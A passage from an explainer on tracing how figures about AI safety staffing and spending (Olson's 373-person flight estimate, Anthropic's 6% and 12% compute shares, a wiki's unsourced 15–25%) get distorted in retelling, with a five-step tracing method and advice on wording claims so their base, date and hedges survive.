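Mentat changes "might" to "would" and omits the column's date, but it keeps the count, the total and the companies. The free part of the column has no warnings about the undefined roles, but Mentat adds them, so a retelling can be more careful than the text most people see.

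Intelligibberish's article looks well sourced because it keeps the author and the date, but it drops nearly everything a reader would need to judge the claim. Its headline also widens the population from four companies to the whole field and narrows the work from safety roles of any kind to research. The headline's claim about the field is false by McAleese's count of about 600 technical safety researchers, since large airliners usually seat between 300 and 500 people.

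The original is partly to blame. Olson's first sentence doesn't mention any companies, and "these companies" appears only in the next paragraph. A reader who stopped at the paywall could easily think that the flight held everyone who works on AI safety.

Even an exact quotation can lose a hedge. Intelligibberish correctly quotes Olson's remark that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error, but omits the start of the sentence, which describes the evidence as a rough estimate. Olson was comparing investment in safety roles with the money spent on making AI more powerful. Mentat instead uses "rounding error" as the title of an item about 3.4% of employees, a share that is small but too large to call a rounding error.

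Intelligibberish also focuses on the seven members of OpenAI's disbanded Mission Alignment team and gives no figure for the rest of the company's safety staff. A hurried reader might conclude that OpenAI had only seven people working on safety, though Mentat reports about 200.

### Two meanings for Anthropic's 12%

The 6% in Anthropic's September disclosure has been repeated fairly accurately. Five weeks later, EconoTimes still described it as safety's share of research compute for July 13 to 20, but didn't mention that Anthropic had excluded mixed-purpose work. It also left out the caution, which IT之家 had included, that compute is a poor measure of the whole safety effort.

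The 12% in the same disclosure now has two meanings. IT之家, reporting within a day of publication, gave it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. In the EconoTimes item of October 25, it is AI-driven research's share of all research compute. If research used 100 units of compute that week, the two versions look like this:

| | IT之家's version | EconoTimes' version |
|---|---|---|
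| Compute for AI-driven research | At most 50 units | 12 units |
| Safety's share of that compute | 12% | Unknown |
| Safety's share of all research compute | 6% | 6% |

Both versions are arithmetically possible. IT之家's is earlier, which favors it, and more complicated. Writers in a hurry usually simplify a quantity, so a slip from IT之家's version to EconoTimes' is easier to imagine than the reverse. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A company discussing that limit would naturally publish the share those agents already use, which is what EconoTimes describes.

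Anthropic's own wording would settle what the 12% means, so an analyst should quote the relevant sentence from the post's section on measuring compute allocation before relying on the figure. Counting how many outlets favor each version wouldn't help, because they may have copied one another. The conclusion that AI systems drove a larger share of safety research than of research overall holds only if IT之家's version is correct. The estimate of safety's share of research spending doesn't depend on the 12%.

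A writer could just as easily misreport the disclosure's automation figures. Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, and IT之家 reports that it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% and fully autonomous on none. The writer could give "the share of research done by AI" as 0%, 26% or more than 90%, and each number would have a genuine source.

### A figure that leads back to its own website

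Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Impact Assessment Model* puts Anthropic's spending on safety research at $100–200 million a year, or about 15–25% of its research and development spending. The page is a useful example of how a figure spreads, but it contains no evidence of what Anthropic spends.

The table lists "Core Views" as the source for the figure. That entry links to another page of the same wiki, whose summary repeats the 15–25% and the $100–200 million without giving a source for either. Anthropic published an essay called *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023, so a reader who doesn't follow the link could mistake the figure for the company's own. The source listed for the number of safety researchers is "Company estimates", and the source for the size of the interpretability team is the team itself. None of these entries identifies a document that explains how the number was estimated.

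The page also gives the $100–200 million figure as the budget for Anthropic's safety research in one table and as the value of that research in others, though research can be worth much more or much less than it costs. The page then subtracts the expected harm of faster AI development and arrives at a net loss of $2.4 billion a year. It describes the figures in that calculation as highly speculative, but the warning comes well after the table with the budget.

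If $100–200 million is 15–25% of research spending, the total is between $400 million and about $1.3 billion. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's training costs for 2025 at $4.1 billion, so the percentage and the dollar amount can't both describe that year. They might fit an earlier year, since Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Neither figure has a date, so readers can't tell whether one is out of date or both are guesses.

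The wiki is online at more than one address, so a search may list the same page several times. An analyst who treated each result as a separate source would mistake one text for several that agree. Any outside page that cites the wiki for this figure is also just a copy, even if its publisher is reputable.

### How to trace a figure

The procedure has five steps:

1. Search for the exact number together with a distinctive word from the claim. "373" is useless alone but works with "AI safety". Try other forms too, such as "15 to 25 percent", and other languages, since an early detailed report may not be in English.
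2. Put the results in order of publication. Ignore the dates of later updates and allow for time zones. IT之家 dates Anthropic's post to September 18 and EconoTimes to September 17, but there was only one post. IT之家's report appeared at 7:19 in the morning in China, when it was still the previous afternoon in California.
3. Open every page that a result cites and look for the number on it. If it isn't there, record a dead end and go back a step.
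4. Stop at the first page with a method, meaning an explanation of what someone counted or measured and how. The oldest page isn't necessarily the origin, because its author may have copied a source that is no longer online.
5. Compare the wording at each step with the original, and note where the base, date, scope, hedge or quantity changed.

An answer from an AI search tool is one more retelling, so the analyst still has to open the pages it cites.

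The figures traced here end in three different places:

| Figure | Where the trail ends | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one flight | Olson's column, with no published method | Origin known, method unknown, scope widened in a retelling |
| 12% | Anthropic's post | Origin known, meaning disputed between retellings |
| 15–25% | The wiki's own pages | No origin found |

A figure with a known author but no stated method is still much better than one whose sources only cite each other, because the author can supply the missing evidence. Olson could publish the list of roles behind the 373, and readers could then check it.

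### When there is no origin to find

An analyst who can't find a figure's origin should record "no origin found", with the date and the places searched, so that the next person doesn't have to repeat the search. The analyst can also write to whoever published the figure. McAleese's reply to a reader's comment, for example, is the best evidence of what his count covers.

The figure should stay out of every range and average until its origin is found. Even a small weight would be arbitrary, and the figure might be a distorted copy of a source already in the calculation. In the worked example, the range for safety's share of Anthropic's research spending ends at 16.9%. Including the wiki's figure would extend it to 25% without adding any evidence.

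Leaving a figure out doesn't show that it is false. An analyst who claims that Anthropic does not spend 15–25% of its research budget on safety needs evidence for that too, and part of that range overlaps with the worked example's range. If the analyst found an old interview saying that "about a fifth" of a company's researchers worked on safety, that might be where 15–25% came from, but the resemblance wouldn't prove it.

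### Why people quote one number anyway

There is a good case for using a simple number. Few people would have read a column about safety staffing that opened with six conditions, and the image of the flight conveyed the right order of magnitude for the four companies. If a figure has too many qualifications, people may not repeat it and may cite a worse one instead. A single number is also easier to challenge than a page of careful prose, because a critic knows exactly what to check.

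Repeating a figure without its caveats is most defensible when the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Someone arguing that safety staff are a small minority at the leading companies can say "about 3%", because the argument would hold at 2% or 6%. Leaving out the caveats is much less defensible for comparisons and targets. If a lawmaker proposed that companies spend at least 10% on safety, the dispute would be about what the 10% is a share of and what counts as safety spending, so "Anthropic spends 6%" would mislead both sides without those details.

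The 70% irrigation figure shows the risk of relying on a simple number for too long. According to Puy and colleagues, a climate model used it as an input, and the World Bank used it to argue that water would have to move from farms to cities and industry. The figure gave only a rough impression of scale, which wasn't enough to support either use.

### Wording that holds together

Writers can make the important parts of a sentence hard to remove. The base should come directly after the number, as in "6% of research compute", because a base in the next sentence will disappear first. A count with its total is even better. "373 of more than 11,000 employees at four companies" includes the scope and the base, and lets readers work out the percentage.

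The date belongs in the same clause as the figure. Adding "in one week of July 2026" takes only six words and helps keep people from repeating the figure as a permanent fact about the company. People are also more likely to repeat a hedge when it is part of the number, as in "about 6%" or "5% to 17%", than when it is in a separate warning.

| Easily misread | Harder to misread |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic spends 6% on safety" | "Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026" |
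| "Every AI safety researcher could fit on one flight" | "The roughly 373 safety staff counted at four AI companies in March 2026 could fit on one flight" |
| "Anthropic puts 15–25% of research spending into safety" | "One wiki puts the share at 15–25%, with no traceable source" |

A simple check is to cut the sentence at each comma and read what is left. "Anthropic spends 6% on safety, although this covers only research compute in a single week" is accurate, but becomes wrong if it is cut at the comma. The version in the table has no comma, so a careless editor would have to rewrite it to make it wrong.

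When two percentages appear close together, each needs its own stated base, especially when one is double the other, like Anthropic's 6% and 12%. Headlines have less room, but EconoTimes did well with "Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July". The headline omitted the year and gave a month for a figure that covered one week, but it kept the company, the base and the fact that Anthropic made the estimate itself.
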